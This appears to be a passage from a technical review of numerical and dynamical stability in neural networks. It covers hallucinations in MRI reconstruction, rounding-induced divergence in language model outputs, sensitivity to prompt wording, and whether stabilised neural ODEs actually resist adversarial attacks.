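A toy problem shows how such a barrier can arise when a computer can read only finitely many digits of its data. The task is to minimise $x_1 + (1+u)x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The solution is (1, 0) if $u$ is positive and (0, 1) if $u$ is negative. If every digit of $u$ read so far is zero, $u$ may still be slightly positive or negative, so any answer the program gives could be wrong. A program that waits for a nonzero digit never finishes if $u$ is exactly zero. So no program can find a solution for every $u$, even though one always exists.

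The theorem proves that such problems exist but does not show that MRI is one of them. For a medical image, the barrier matters a great deal if $K$ is 3 but has no practical importance if $K$ is 10. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) notes that Colbrook and colleagues' theory also provides a way to compute accurate, stable networks under certain conditions, such as sparsity in levels. An image is sparse in levels if it has only a limited number of significant components at each scale of detail.

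Related theorems identify other limits on accuracy and stability. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that for many simple classification problems, training with a fixed architecture gives networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, although networks that are both accurate and stable exist. *Limitations of Deep Learning for Inverse Problems on Digital Hardware* (2022) derives a limit on accuracy from the way digital computers work. *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* (2026) proves that networks can reach arbitrarily high precision only if the problem is conditionally well-posed, which means roughly that among the images under consideration, nearly equal measurements always come from nearly equal images.

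### Realistic details that are not there

Newer reconstruction methods often use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a realistic image remains. Repeated runs on the same scan can give different images. In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) study hallucinations, which are realistic-looking but false details. They cover diffusion models by treating the output as a set of images.

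Iagaru and colleagues consider all the realistic images that fit a scan to within the noise. If two of these images are a distance $D$ apart, any reconstruction is at least $D/2$ away from one of them, and the scan doesn't contain enough information to determine which is correct. They prove that if a method's outputs are always realistic and fit the measurements, no false detail can be larger than the greatest ambiguity the scanner leaves. They also prove that small false details are unavoidable if the outputs change too little with noise, or if they fit the measurements and are too similar to one another. A very stable method can therefore hallucinate too, because it gives nearly the same picture for two different patients.

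One way to look for hallucinations is to run a diffusion model many times and distrust the areas where its images differ. Iagaru and colleagues warn that this can fail if the model produces unrealistic images or images outside the true distribution, because a false detail that appears in every run looks certain. They estimate the ambiguity from the scanner's equations and a collection of realistic images, without the true picture. They tested this approach on accelerated MRI, satellite images and handwritten digits, and report that it also works for modern generative models.

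Hallucinations also occur in clinical practice. Iagaru and colleagues quote a study of accelerated brain MRI using Deep Resolve Boost, a deep-learning reconstruction system. Image quality matched or exceeded that of standard scans in 95.7% of sequences, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts. In two patients, artefacts in the temporal lobes resembled lesions that other scans ruled out. The study compared fast scans reconstructed by the network with slower standard scans, so the figures don't separate the effect of the network from that of taking fewer measurements. The review *Prostate MRI Using Deep Learning Reconstruction in Response to Cancer Screening Demands* reports that the risk of hallucination rises as scans get faster. The kernel argument predicts this, because fewer measurements leave a larger null space.

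## Are language models unstable under small changes?

Tiny changes often alter the text a language model writes, but they alter its final answer less often. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran a small reasoning model on 500 maths problems under 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The text differed between some combinations for more than 90% of the problems, but the standard deviation of accuracy was only about one percentage point. Answers change far more often on harder problems, or when a model reaches its length limit before it finishes.

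Small changes can enter a language model's computation in three places. Rounding in the arithmetic varies between machines, even if the prompt and the weights are identical. Researchers can slightly change the prompt's embedding, the numbers that represent it inside the network, by an amount that no typed text could produce. A user can reword the prompt without changing its meaning, which alters the network's input far more than the other two.

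### How one token changes everything after it

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Under greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Nothing in this procedure is random, so the same prompt should give the same output every time.

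Yuan and colleagues show why two runs of a language model on the same question may not produce the same text. In one example, the two runs were identical up to a certain point. In the first run, the next token was "know", with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". In the second, "have" was ahead, with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know". Every later token depends on all the text before it, so the two texts could develop differently from there.

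The two runs differed only in rounding. BF16, a common 16-bit number format, has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first gives 0.0043, and adding that to 1 rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time leaves 1 unchanged, because each is too small to round up. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split depends on the type of chip, the number of chips and how many requests they process together, so a user's output can depend on other people's requests.

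In an example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the output of the model Qwen3-8B changed from token 58 onwards when a prompt was run in a batch of eight copies instead of alone. Batches of 32 and 128 copies gave the same output as the prompt alone. Repeating the test gave a different pattern, so the change was not specific to batches of eight.

### Huge ratios from rounding steps

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, nudged prompt embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, mostly in 32-bit arithmetic. If $f(x)$ is the network's last hidden state for the embedding $x$, and $v$ is a direction of length one, their measure of sensitivity is

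$$D(\epsilon, v) = \frac{\|f(x+\epsilon v) - f(x)\|_2}{\epsilon}.$$

They describe three regimes, depending on the size of the nudge $\epsilon$:

- **Constant:** rounding removes the nudge, and the output stays the same to the last bit.
- **Chaotic:** the nudge survives but rounding errors dominate its effect. The ratio can exceed a million, and it hardly depends on the direction.
- **Signal-dominated:** the nudge is large enough, for example 0.1, that the output follows the network's true sensitivity, which differs between directions.

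They then moved each embedding along a line in tiny steps and, at each step, divided the change in output by the change in input. The prompts came from TruthfulQA, a set of general questions, and AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. The last column gives the average difference between the top token's score and the runner-up's.

| Model and prompts | Median ratio | Mean ratio | Largest movement of the hidden state | Lead of the top token |
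|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | 0 | $6.8\times10^5$ | 0.0003 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TruthfulQA | 0 | $2.6\times10^5$ | 0.0003 | 0.98 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0 | $3.8\times10^6$ | 0.0001 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0 | $8.8\times10^6$ | 0.015 | 0.54 |

The median is zero because most steps changed nothing. The mean is huge because, as Islam and colleagues explain, an occasional small jump is divided by a far smaller step. A jump of 0.0001 over a step of $10^{-12}$ gives a ratio of 100 million, and the same jump over half the step would give twice that. If the steps are equal, the mean is the total length of the jumps divided by the total length of the steps, so jumps back and forth add up even when the output ends where it began. The small movements in the table show that the jumps did not build up into a large change.

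These ratios are therefore a poor guide to the Lyapunov exponent, which uses the limit that the ratio approaches for ever smaller nudges in exact arithmetic. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the largest singular value of Llama's Jacobian is 615, so no infinitely small nudge grows more than 615-fold. Over 32 layers, this gives a finite-time exponent of

$$\frac{\ln 615}{32} \approx 0.20.$$

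A single tiny change gave an estimate above 900. Averaging over 100 runs with added noise cancelled most of the rounding error and lowered the estimate to about 600. Llama does amplify some small changes strongly, but the ratios in the millions come from rounding error.

Rounding can change the output only if the top two tokens are almost tied. In three of the table's four rows, the top token's average lead changed by less than 0.0001 during the sweep. To test the effect on predictions, Islam and colleagues altered the embedding of the France prompt until its top two tokens were nearly level, then checked a grid of points $10^{-10}$ apart. Between 15.4% and 16.3% of neighbouring points had different top tokens. These rates come from a near-tie constructed for one prompt, so they do not measure how often ordinary predictions are fragile. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains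 failure rates of 23% to 31% in systems of several cooperating AI agents, but they did not test any such system.

The frequency of near-ties between the top two tokens in ordinary text therefore matters more than the size of the ratios. Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens are often very close in reasoning models, which also write long texts. If rounding had a one in 1,000 chance of changing each token, a text of 100 tokens would change about 10% of the time and a text of 5,000 tokens more than 99% of the time.

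### Which parts of a transformer amplify a nudge

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tested how small changes to a prompt's embedding affect the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. They changed the embedding by 0.00025 to 0.0005 and decoded greedily. In about 90% of the pairs of runs, the two texts were identical at first, and the gap between their hidden states could shrink. Then one token differed, and the gap quickly grew to its maximum.

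The finite-time Lyapunov exponent was negative before the first different token and positive after it. Because the gap grows in jumps, Jaca and colleagues could not obtain a reliable exponent for the whole process. The exponent of 0.993 that they do report describes how a nudge's effect scales with its size within one pass through the network, where doubling the nudge roughly doubles the effect. The nudges were close in size to the spacing of 16-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1, about 0.0005, so rounding may have contributed to the divergence.

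To find out where nudges grow, they computed the Jacobians of the four components of a transformer layer, and repeated this analysis on a second model, Phi-4-mini:

- **Self-attention** brings in information from earlier tokens. Its spectral norm is above 1 in every layer and grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.
- **The feed-forward block** processes each token separately. Its spectral norm is also above 1 in every layer, and it stretches even randomly chosen nudges on average, except in the first few layers.
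- **Normalisation** rescales the state to a standard size. It removes the part of a nudge that points along the state and divides the rest by the state's root mean square.
- **The residual connection** adds a block's input to its output, so it carries the nudge forward, including the part that normalisation removed from the block's input.

Whether normalisation shrinks or enlarges a small change depends on the size of the state, although Jaca and colleagues describe it as a stabilising force. For the state (3, 4), whose root mean square is 3.5, normalisation shrinks a small perpendicular change by a factor of 3.5, but for (0.3, 0.4) it enlarges the same change by a factor of 2.8. Across the whole network, small changes grew quickly in the first few layers, levelled off, and shrank in the last ones.

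Another experiment restricted how far back the model could attend. When each token could attend only to itself, the runs never diverged, because nothing carried the nudge forward. With very short windows, they diverged almost at once. With intermediate windows, they stayed together because the model generated enough identical tokens to fill the window before the nudge could change one, and the nudged prompt was then out of reach. With long windows, the prompt stayed within reach and the runs diverged after a delay. Picking a single token at each step can thus erase a small difference completely if the model can no longer attend to where the difference began.

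As the first section's two-layer example showed, a whole network can stretch nudges much less than the product of its layers' spectral norms. The two are equal only if the direction that each layer stretches most arrives at the next layer in the direction which that layer stretches most. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, measured how training affects this alignment in two small models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, whose developers saved copies throughout training. With $\sigma_\ell$ for the spectral norm of layer $\ell$ and $\sigma$ for that of the whole stack, the alignment is

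$$\kappa = \frac{\ln \sigma}{\sum_\ell \ln \sigma_\ell},$$

which equals 1 if the directions line up perfectly.

| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean exponent of single layers | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole stack, per layer | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment $\kappa$ | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

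The first row, unlike the second, subtracts the growth of the state itself. Training made single layers much more expansive but also less aligned, so the expansion of the whole network changed far less. Together, the six layers of the trained Pythia-70M stretch a small change by a factor of at most about $e^{6.6} \approx 740$. With perfect alignment, the factor would be around 100 million. Farid used eight prompts of 16 tokens each and did not test whether lower alignment makes a model's predictions more robust.

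### Feeding back an average instead of a token

Some newer methods do not pick a token at every step. Soft Thinking, for example, feeds the network a weighted average of token embeddings, so small differences are no longer lost when the software picks a token. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied a simplified version with a fixed prompt followed by a single embedding $x$, which each step replaces with

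$$F(x) = \sum_t p_t\, e_t, \qquad p = \text{softmax}(z(x)/T).$$

Here $e_t$ is the embedding of token $t$, $z(x)$ holds the scores and $T$ is the temperature, which spreads the probabilities more evenly as it rises. If the model uses the same embeddings for input and output, the derivative of one step is

$$DF = \frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\, J,$$

where $J$ is the network's Jacobian up to its last hidden state and $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the probabilities $p$. With two tokens whose embeddings are the numbers 0 and 1, the covariance is 0.25 when they are equally likely and about 0.01 when one has a probability of 99%. The loop is therefore most sensitive when several tokens compete.

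This gives a condition for stability. The variance of a quantity confined to an interval of width $d$ is at most $d^2/4$. If no two embeddings are further than $d$ apart and the network never stretches a nudge by more than $L$, one step multiplies any gap by at most $d^2L/(4T)$. When

$$T > \frac{d^2 L}{4},$$

every step shrinks all gaps, and the loop converges to a single fixed point from any start. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, $d$ is 1.21 and the threshold is at least 2,700, a temperature at which all tokens would be almost equally likely. Models normally run at temperatures around 1 or below, so the guarantee has no practical use. It is also far from the point where chaos stops: in four sweeps, Jones found chaotic loops only at temperatures between about 0.6 and 1.9, mixed with loops that repeat the same few words.

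Eleven of 14 models showed chaos at some temperature without further intervention. Adding a fixed vector to the network's internal state widened the chaotic regions and made even the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 chaotic. Its exponents reached 0.64 per step, a rate at which small differences roughly double every step.

Jones ran 192 chaotic and 192 repeating loops of the smallest model twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the software grouped them into batches. The most probable tokens changed in 173 of the chaotic loops but only seven of the repeating ones. When the computation had the same shape both times, each loop's two runs were identical to the last bit. This experiment shows instability more directly than the ratios of Islam and colleagues, because it compares how differences grow over many steps with the growth the exponent predicts. In BF16, however, the two runs diverged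 within a step or two for almost all the loops, including the repeating ones.

### When the text changes but the answer does not

A reasoning model can solve an equation in two ways and get the same result, so a change in its text matters less than a change in its answer. Yuan and colleagues measured the accuracy of four models with greedy decoding under all 12 combinations of two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. The table gives the standard deviation of the accuracy in percentage points. AIME 2024 has 30 competition problems, and MATH500 has 500 mostly easier ones.

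| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, 32-bit | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

Much of the difference between the two tests comes from their size. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and if answers change independently, the same instability makes scores vary about four times as much on a set of 30 problems as on a set of 500. For the first model the ratio is nearly nine, so its answers seem less stable on the harder problems. In 32-bit arithmetic only 2.2% of that model's MATH500 texts diverged, which confirms that rounding was the cause. Averaging over 64 randomly sampled attempts per AIME problem also reduced the same model's standard deviation in BF16 to 0.37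 points.

Accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, because newly right answers offset newly wrong ones. Jones counted how many answers to 256 school-level problems changed between batches of 16 and batches of eight. Qwen2.5-7B gave different answers to 2.3% of the problems with ordinary greedy decoding and 21% with Soft Thinking. With Soft Thinking, answers to only 6.2% of problems switched between right and wrong, because many of the changed answers were wrong both times.

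Three reasoning models, including the 32-billion-parameter QwQ, changed 10% to 22% of their answers between two runs with ordinary sampling. All 132 changes occurred on problems where the model reached a length limit in at least one run. No answer changed on the 477 problems where the model finished within the limits in both runs. The limits were short: 1,536 tokens for reasoning and 256 for the answer. When Jones raised the reasoning limit to 4,096 tokens for one of the models and used a smaller set of problems, 17% of its answers still changed.

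Changing the software can have a larger effect than changing the batch. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) compares five open models on four tests in up to six programs, with the same weights, chip and greedy decoding. In six of the 20 comparisons, the best and worst programs were less than one point apart, but the gap reached 16.6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on school-level maths. For that model, 27% of the answers from Ollama differed from those of the reference program. Pape and colleagues trace part of the variation to default settings that affect how programs process the model's next-token scores, so rounding was not the only cause. The same model's vulnerability to prompts designed to elicit harmful content also varied by 8.9 points between programs.

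Engineers can remove much of the variation by using full 32-bit arithmetic, but this doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which saves 34% of the memory and keeps divergence below 3.4%. Another approach makes each result independent of the batch, but *LLM-42* (2026) found that throughput fell by 56% when one of 11 requests needed this guarantee. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the size and layout of the batches, and reproduced its test outputs exactly on three types of chip. The tests of changed answers all used open models of at most 32 billion parameters, so it is less clear how often the largest current models change their answers.

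### Harmless rewording

Even with exact arithmetic, rewording a prompt can change a model's output, because the reworded prompt is a different input. *The Wording Effect* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Sclar and colleagues that formatting alone can move a model's accuracy by tens of points. Tests on newer models have found much smaller average effects. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse what they remember about a user, compared 50 prompts with paraphrases. In its test of whether memories leak into unrelated topics, the failure rate went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a difference of one prompt, and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models what to protect first, such as a painting or a dog left out in the rain. Across 262 pairs of prompts, rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in the models'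 overall choices.

Averages can hide changed answers here too. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that models sometimes answer a question correctly but fail on a paraphrase of it, and that it is also common for them to fail on the original but answer the paraphrase correctly. Memorisation of test questions would explain only the failures on paraphrases, so part of what looks like memorisation may be sensitivity to wording.

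A model's worst-case accuracy over several wordings of a question can be much lower than its average accuracy, just as robust accuracy can be much lower than accuracy under random noise. If a model answers each of five wordings correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all five right only 59% of the time. *The Wording Effect* therefore proposes reporting the worst and best accuracy over checked rewordings next to the usual score. As with an attack on an image classifier, the worst accuracy found this way is an upper estimate of the true worst case, because the model could do worse on an untested rewording.

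The wording of the answer options also affects scores. Some multiple-choice tests score a model by the probability it assigns to the text of each option. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tried several paraphrases of each option and used the best-scoring one. In open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, this narrowed the gap between English and Spanish scores, typically by lowering the higher score and raising the lower one.

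## Does building stability into a network make it robust?

Building stability into a network usually makes it somewhat harder to fool, but much less so than the first published results suggested. Under strong attacks, adversarial training does better than any of the stability methods below. Building in stability works best in certified Lipschitz networks, which limit how much the whole network, including its first and last layers, can amplify a change in the input.

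### Layers as steps through time

As the first section noted, a layer that adds a correction to its input resembles one step of a simulation:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + h\,f(x_k).$$

As the step size $h$ shrinks, the network approaches a differential equation, $dx/dt = f(x)$, solved from time 0 to time $T$. A network defined by such an equation is called a neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. Its starting state is the image or a set of features computed from it. If the designer chooses $f$ so that nearby states converge or separate slowly, a small change to the image should stay small.

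De Marinis, Guglielmi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation*, use a standard bound on this separation. Let $g = x - y$ be the gap between two runs, and let $J$ be the Jacobian of $f$. By the mean value theorem, there is a point between $x$ and $y$ at which

$$\frac{1}{2}\frac{d}{dt}\|g\|^2 = g^\top\big(f(x)-f(y)\big) = g^\top J g = g^\top\,\frac{J+J^\top}{2}\,g \;\le\; \mu(J)\,\|g\|^2 .$$

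Here $\mu(J)$, the logarithmic norm, is the largest eigenvalue of $(J+J^\top)/2$. If it never exceeds $\delta$, the gap grows at a rate of at most $\delta$, so

$$\|g(T)\| \le e^{\delta T}\,\|g(0)\| .$$

For $T = 1$, the factor is 0.61 if $\delta = -0.5$, 1 if $\delta = 0$ and 7.4 if $\delta = 2$. No input can then have a finite-time Lyapunov exponent above $\delta$ per unit of time.

The eigenvalues of $J$ would not give this guarantee. For example, the matrix with rows (−1, 10) and (0, −1) has −1 as its only eigenvalue, but its logarithmic norm is 4. A gap that starts as (0, 1) grows to a length of 3.7 by time 1 before it decays. The logarithmic norm bounds growth by a factor of 55 at that time, so the bound is valid but loose.

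De Marinis and colleagues also recount an argument that neural ODEs are robust without any such constraint. The argument is that trajectories of a differential equation never cross, so one that starts between two others stays between them. This is true in one dimension, but in two or more dimensions a trajectory can go around another, so the argument gives no useful limit for images.

### Steps that break the guarantee

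A computer can only take finite steps, and these can expand gaps that the exact equation would shrink or preserve. Consider

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -A^\top\sigma(Ax+b),$$

where the slopes of $\sigma$ lie between 0 and 1. With $D$ for the diagonal matrix of these slopes, the Jacobian is $-A^\top D A$, which is symmetric and has no positive eigenvalues. The exact equation therefore never expands a gap. One step of size $h$ multiplies gaps by the matrix $I - hA^\top D A$, whose eigenvalues lie between $1-h\|A\|^2$ and 1. The step is safe if $h \le 2/\|A\|^2$. If $\|A\| = 3$, the limit is 0.22, and a step of size 1 could enlarge a gap eightfold.

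For some equations, no step size is small enough to prevent the simple step $I + hS$ from stretching vectors. The equation $dx/dt = Sx$ with $S^\top = -S$ describes a rotation, which preserves all distances. But the simple step stretches a vector rotating at speed $\omega$ by a factor of $\sqrt{1+h^2\omega^2}$, which is 5.1 for $\omega = 5$ and $h = 1$. Smaller steps or a better numerical method reduce the error.

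### Limiting what each layer can stretch

Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, use Lyapunov theory to set a separate limit for each layer. Every layer gets two design parameters, $p$ and $q$, and training keeps the spectral norm of its weights below $1/p^2 + 2|q|/p$. The layers' parameters determine a pair for the whole network, which is supposed to guarantee that

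$$\|\text{output change}\| \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{p^2}+\frac{2q}{p}}\;\|\text{input change}\| .$$

Rahnama and colleagues' own measurements contradict this guarantee. For an MNIST network with $p = 0.89$ and $q = 0.28$, the formula limits the output change to 1.38 times the input change. An input change of 0.1 should therefore move the output by at most 0.138, but PGD moved it by 0.244 on average. They list the limit as 0.435, apparently because they forgot to square the input change. In one of their examples, the layer limits are 1.76, 2.46 and 1.01. Three layers with these limits can stretch a vector by a factor of 4.4, but the formula gives a maximum of 1.2.

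The limits still made the network less sensitive, since the same attack moved an ordinary network's output by 1.233. They also raised accuracy under attack. The table shows results for AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-10 under 100-step PGD. The attack budgets are in the $\ell_2$ norm, and the limited network has $p = 0.90$.

| Training | Accuracy at budget 0.1 | Accuracy at budget 0.4 |
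|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.0% | 36.7% |
| Lyapunov limits | 73.1% | 50.4% |
| Adversarial training | 74.1% | 57.3% |
| Both | 73.7% | 64.3% |

At the larger attack budget, adversarial training helped more than the limits, and combining the two helped most. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where a one-step attack with a budget of 0.4 left an ordinary ResNet-50 with 34% accuracy and the best ResNet-50 with limits with 38%. Rahnama and colleagues do not list accuracies on unmodified images, so it is unclear how much the limits reduce accuracy on those images.

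Requiring every layer to contract is stricter than necessary, because contraction in one layer can cancel expansion in another. *Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (Celledoni, Murari and colleagues, 2022) alternates two kinds of layer. With an orthogonal matrix $A$ and $\sigma(s) = \max(s, s/2)$, the equation $dx/dt = -A^\top\sigma(Ax+b)$ shrinks the distance between two solutions at a rate of at least 0.5, and $dx/dt = \sigma(Ax+b)$ expands it at a rate of at most 1. Running the expanding equation for a time $t_1$ and the contracting equation for a time $t_2$ changes the distance by a factor of at most $e^{t_1 - t_2/2}$, so the pair does not expand distances if $t_2$ is at least twice $t_1$.

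On a toy problem with points in a plane, the alternating networks had a median test accuracy of 98% and a median total running time of 1.84, compared with 97.33% and 19.82 for contractive layers alone. Celledoni and colleagues treat this time as a measure of complexity, so the alternating networks solved the problem with a much simpler motion. For CIFAR-10, Murari and Sherry, in *Dynamical systems-based neural networks with increased robustness*, describe the contractive networks as significantly more robust than similar unconstrained ones, and the mixed networks as about equally robust but more expressive. They say it is still an open question how to close the gap in accuracy on unattacked data.

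### Correcting weights and penalising growth

Instead of fixing the form of the layers in advance, De Marinis and colleagues train an ordinary neural ODE and then correct it. Its equation is $dx/dt = \sigma(Ax+b)$ with 64 state variables and $T = 1$. The Jacobian is $DA$, where $D$ holds the slopes of $\sigma$, which lie between 0.1 and 1. The method works as follows:

1. Find the largest logarithmic norm of $DA$ over all permitted $D$. If it is at most the target $\delta$, leave $A$ alone.
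2. Otherwise, fix a size for the correction and search for the correction of that size that lowers the norm most.
3. Adjust the size until the norm just reaches $\delta$. This gives the smallest sufficient correction, though the search may stop at a local optimum.
4. Freeze the corrected matrix and retrain the rest of the network.

The whole procedure takes about twice as long as ordinary training. Each table entry gives test accuracy, then accuracy under the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at the largest $\ell_\infty$ budget tested. The last column is for a network with the non-expansive equation $dx/dt = -A^\top\sigma(Ax+b)$.

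| Data | Budget | Ordinary neural ODE | Corrected | Non-expansive by design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.12 | 97.67% → 6.20% | 97.72% → 46.89% | 90.20% → 43.72% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.06 | 88.24% → 10.94% | 88.44% → 43.96% | 83.32% → 41.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 74.62% → 32.11% | 76.23% → 47.27% | 75.15% → 41.03% |
| SVHN | 0.012 | 91.73% → 28.20% | 92.18% → 53.25% | 90.71% → 47.86% |

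In De Marinis and colleagues' validation runs, lowering $\delta$ raised accuracy under attack but reduced accuracy on unmodified images. They chose the best $\delta$ separately for each attack size, so the two numbers in an entry can come from different networks. This may be why the corrected networks seem to gain robustness without losing any accuracy.

The attacks were also weak. FGSM takes a single step, and the largest CIFAR-10 budget, 0.006, is about a fifth of the usual 8/255. Multi-step attacks at the same budgets would probably lower all the figures and could change the ranking of the methods.

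Other methods discourage perturbations from growing by adding a penalty during training. *Robust Convolution Neural ODEs via Contractivity-promoting regularization* (Zakwan, Xu and Ferrari Trecate, 2025) penalises the Jacobian of a convolutional neural ODE, or uses a penalty on its weights that takes less computation, and tests the networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST with noise and attacks. Kuehn and Wöhrer penalise the largest finite-time Lyapunov exponent whenever it exceeds 0.05. Their networks, run for a time of 10, separate two interlocking crescents of points.

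Penalising the exponent over the whole run barely changed the predictions, because the final layer, which the penalty doesn't cover, compensated for the slower motion. Penalising it over only the first 2 time units worked better. This removed the ridge of high exponents near the centre and widened the band where the predicted probability was within 0.1 of one half. It also takes less computation.

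Kuehn and Wöhrer describe the result as improved adversarial robustness but report no accuracy under attack. A wider band of uncertainty means fewer confident mistakes near the boundary, and it could help engineers detect attacks. It doesn't increase accuracy under attack unless the boundary moves further from the data.

### Stability or masked gradients?

The most impressive early results for stabilised neural ODEs were largely an artefact of the attack used to test them. In *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) designed a network whose equation is close to a rotation and trained it on unmodified images. It did better than an adversarially trained network under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, and they then investigated why.

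The table gives accuracy under attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.031, about 8/255. The Carlini–Wagner attack follows gradients of the difference between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss. SPSA estimates the best direction from the scores at random nearby points, without using the network's gradients.

| Network | Test accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | Carlini–Wagner | SPSA |
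|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stabilised first layer | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| Stabilised throughout | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| Adversarially trained (TRADES) | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

SPSA is the weakest attack on the adversarially trained network, but it did far more damage than 1,000 steps of PGD to both stabilised networks, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

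Huang and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to the program that solves the differential equation. This adaptive solver sets its step sizes from an estimate of its own error, so the steps change slightly with the image, which they argue disturbs the gradients that PGD needs. When they trained similar networks with a fixed step size of 1, PGD reduced accuracy to 0%. An ordinary neural ODE, without the stabilising design, also appeared robust only with the adaptive solver, keeping 42.69% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 0% with fixed steps.

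The explanation is less certain than the finding. A fixed step of 1 can destroy the stability of a near-rotation, so those networks may have been more fragile. The Carlini–Wagner attack also succeeds by following gradients through the adaptive solver, so the solver cannot be obscuring every useful gradient. Large scores that flatten the cross-entropy loss may have contributed. Whatever the explanation, the attacks in the last two columns found adversarial examples for most images.

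The stability proof is also incomplete. It shows that the Jacobian's eigenvalues have negative real parts at every state, but the Jacobian changes along a run. Gaps between runs can then grow even if each matrix would be stable on its own, as happened with the alternating matrices $B_1$ and $B_2$ in the fifth section.

A later design, SODEF, is meant to have stable equilibrium points, so that an image and its attacked version should converge to the same point. *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports 79.10% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with $\ell_2$ perturbations of up to 0.5, while the other networks in the comparison kept at most 4.06%. The gradient-free Square Attack was too weak in this test to reveal gradient masking, because it left even the network without an ODE layer at 84.52% accuracy, while the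 full AutoAttack suite reduced that network to zero.

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested a version of SODEF built on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. SODEF's developers had reported a robust accuracy of 57.76% at a perturbation size of 8/255, about four points above the original network. They had also tested SODEF on images produced by running AutoAttack against the original network, but AutoAttack returns an unmodified image whenever it fails, so many of those images contained no attack.

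Croce and colleagues instead ran Auto-PGD against the original network for every image, and kept raising the loss after the first error. On 1,000 test images, these attacks reduced SODEF's accuracy to 52.2%, while the original network had 53.9% accuracy under AutoAttack. The added stable layer had not made the network more robust, and may have made it slightly less so.

### What contraction does to the margin

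Even genuine contraction may not make a network more robust, because it can shrink both the attacker's change and the state's distance to the decision boundary by the same factor (see the fifth section). The margin $m$ and the Lipschitz constant $L$ then fall in proportion, so the certified radius, $m/(\sqrt2 L)$, stays the same. Stability makes a network more robust only if training keeps the margin large compared with $L$.

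The two are linked. Suppose two images with different labels are a distance $d$ apart, and the network classifies them correctly with margins $m_1$ and $m_2$. Between the two images, the lead of the first class over the second must fall from at least $m_1$ to at most $-m_2$, so

$$m_1 + m_2 \le \sqrt2\,L\,d .$$

For $d = 2$ and $L = 1$, the average margin is at most 1.41. If there are two classes and the margins are equal, the predicted probability of the correct class is then at most about 80%. With $L = 0.61$ the limit is 70%, and with $L = 7.4$ it is over 99.99%. Cross-entropy keeps decreasing as this probability rises, so ordinary training favours a large $L$.

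Contraction often lowers accuracy in practice, although in principle it need not, because multiplying all the scores by a constant restores the probabilities without changing any prediction. The network that was non-expansive by design was about seven points less accurate than an ordinary neural ODE on MNIST and five points less accurate on FashionMNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was half a point more accurate, perhaps because the constraint reduced overfitting.

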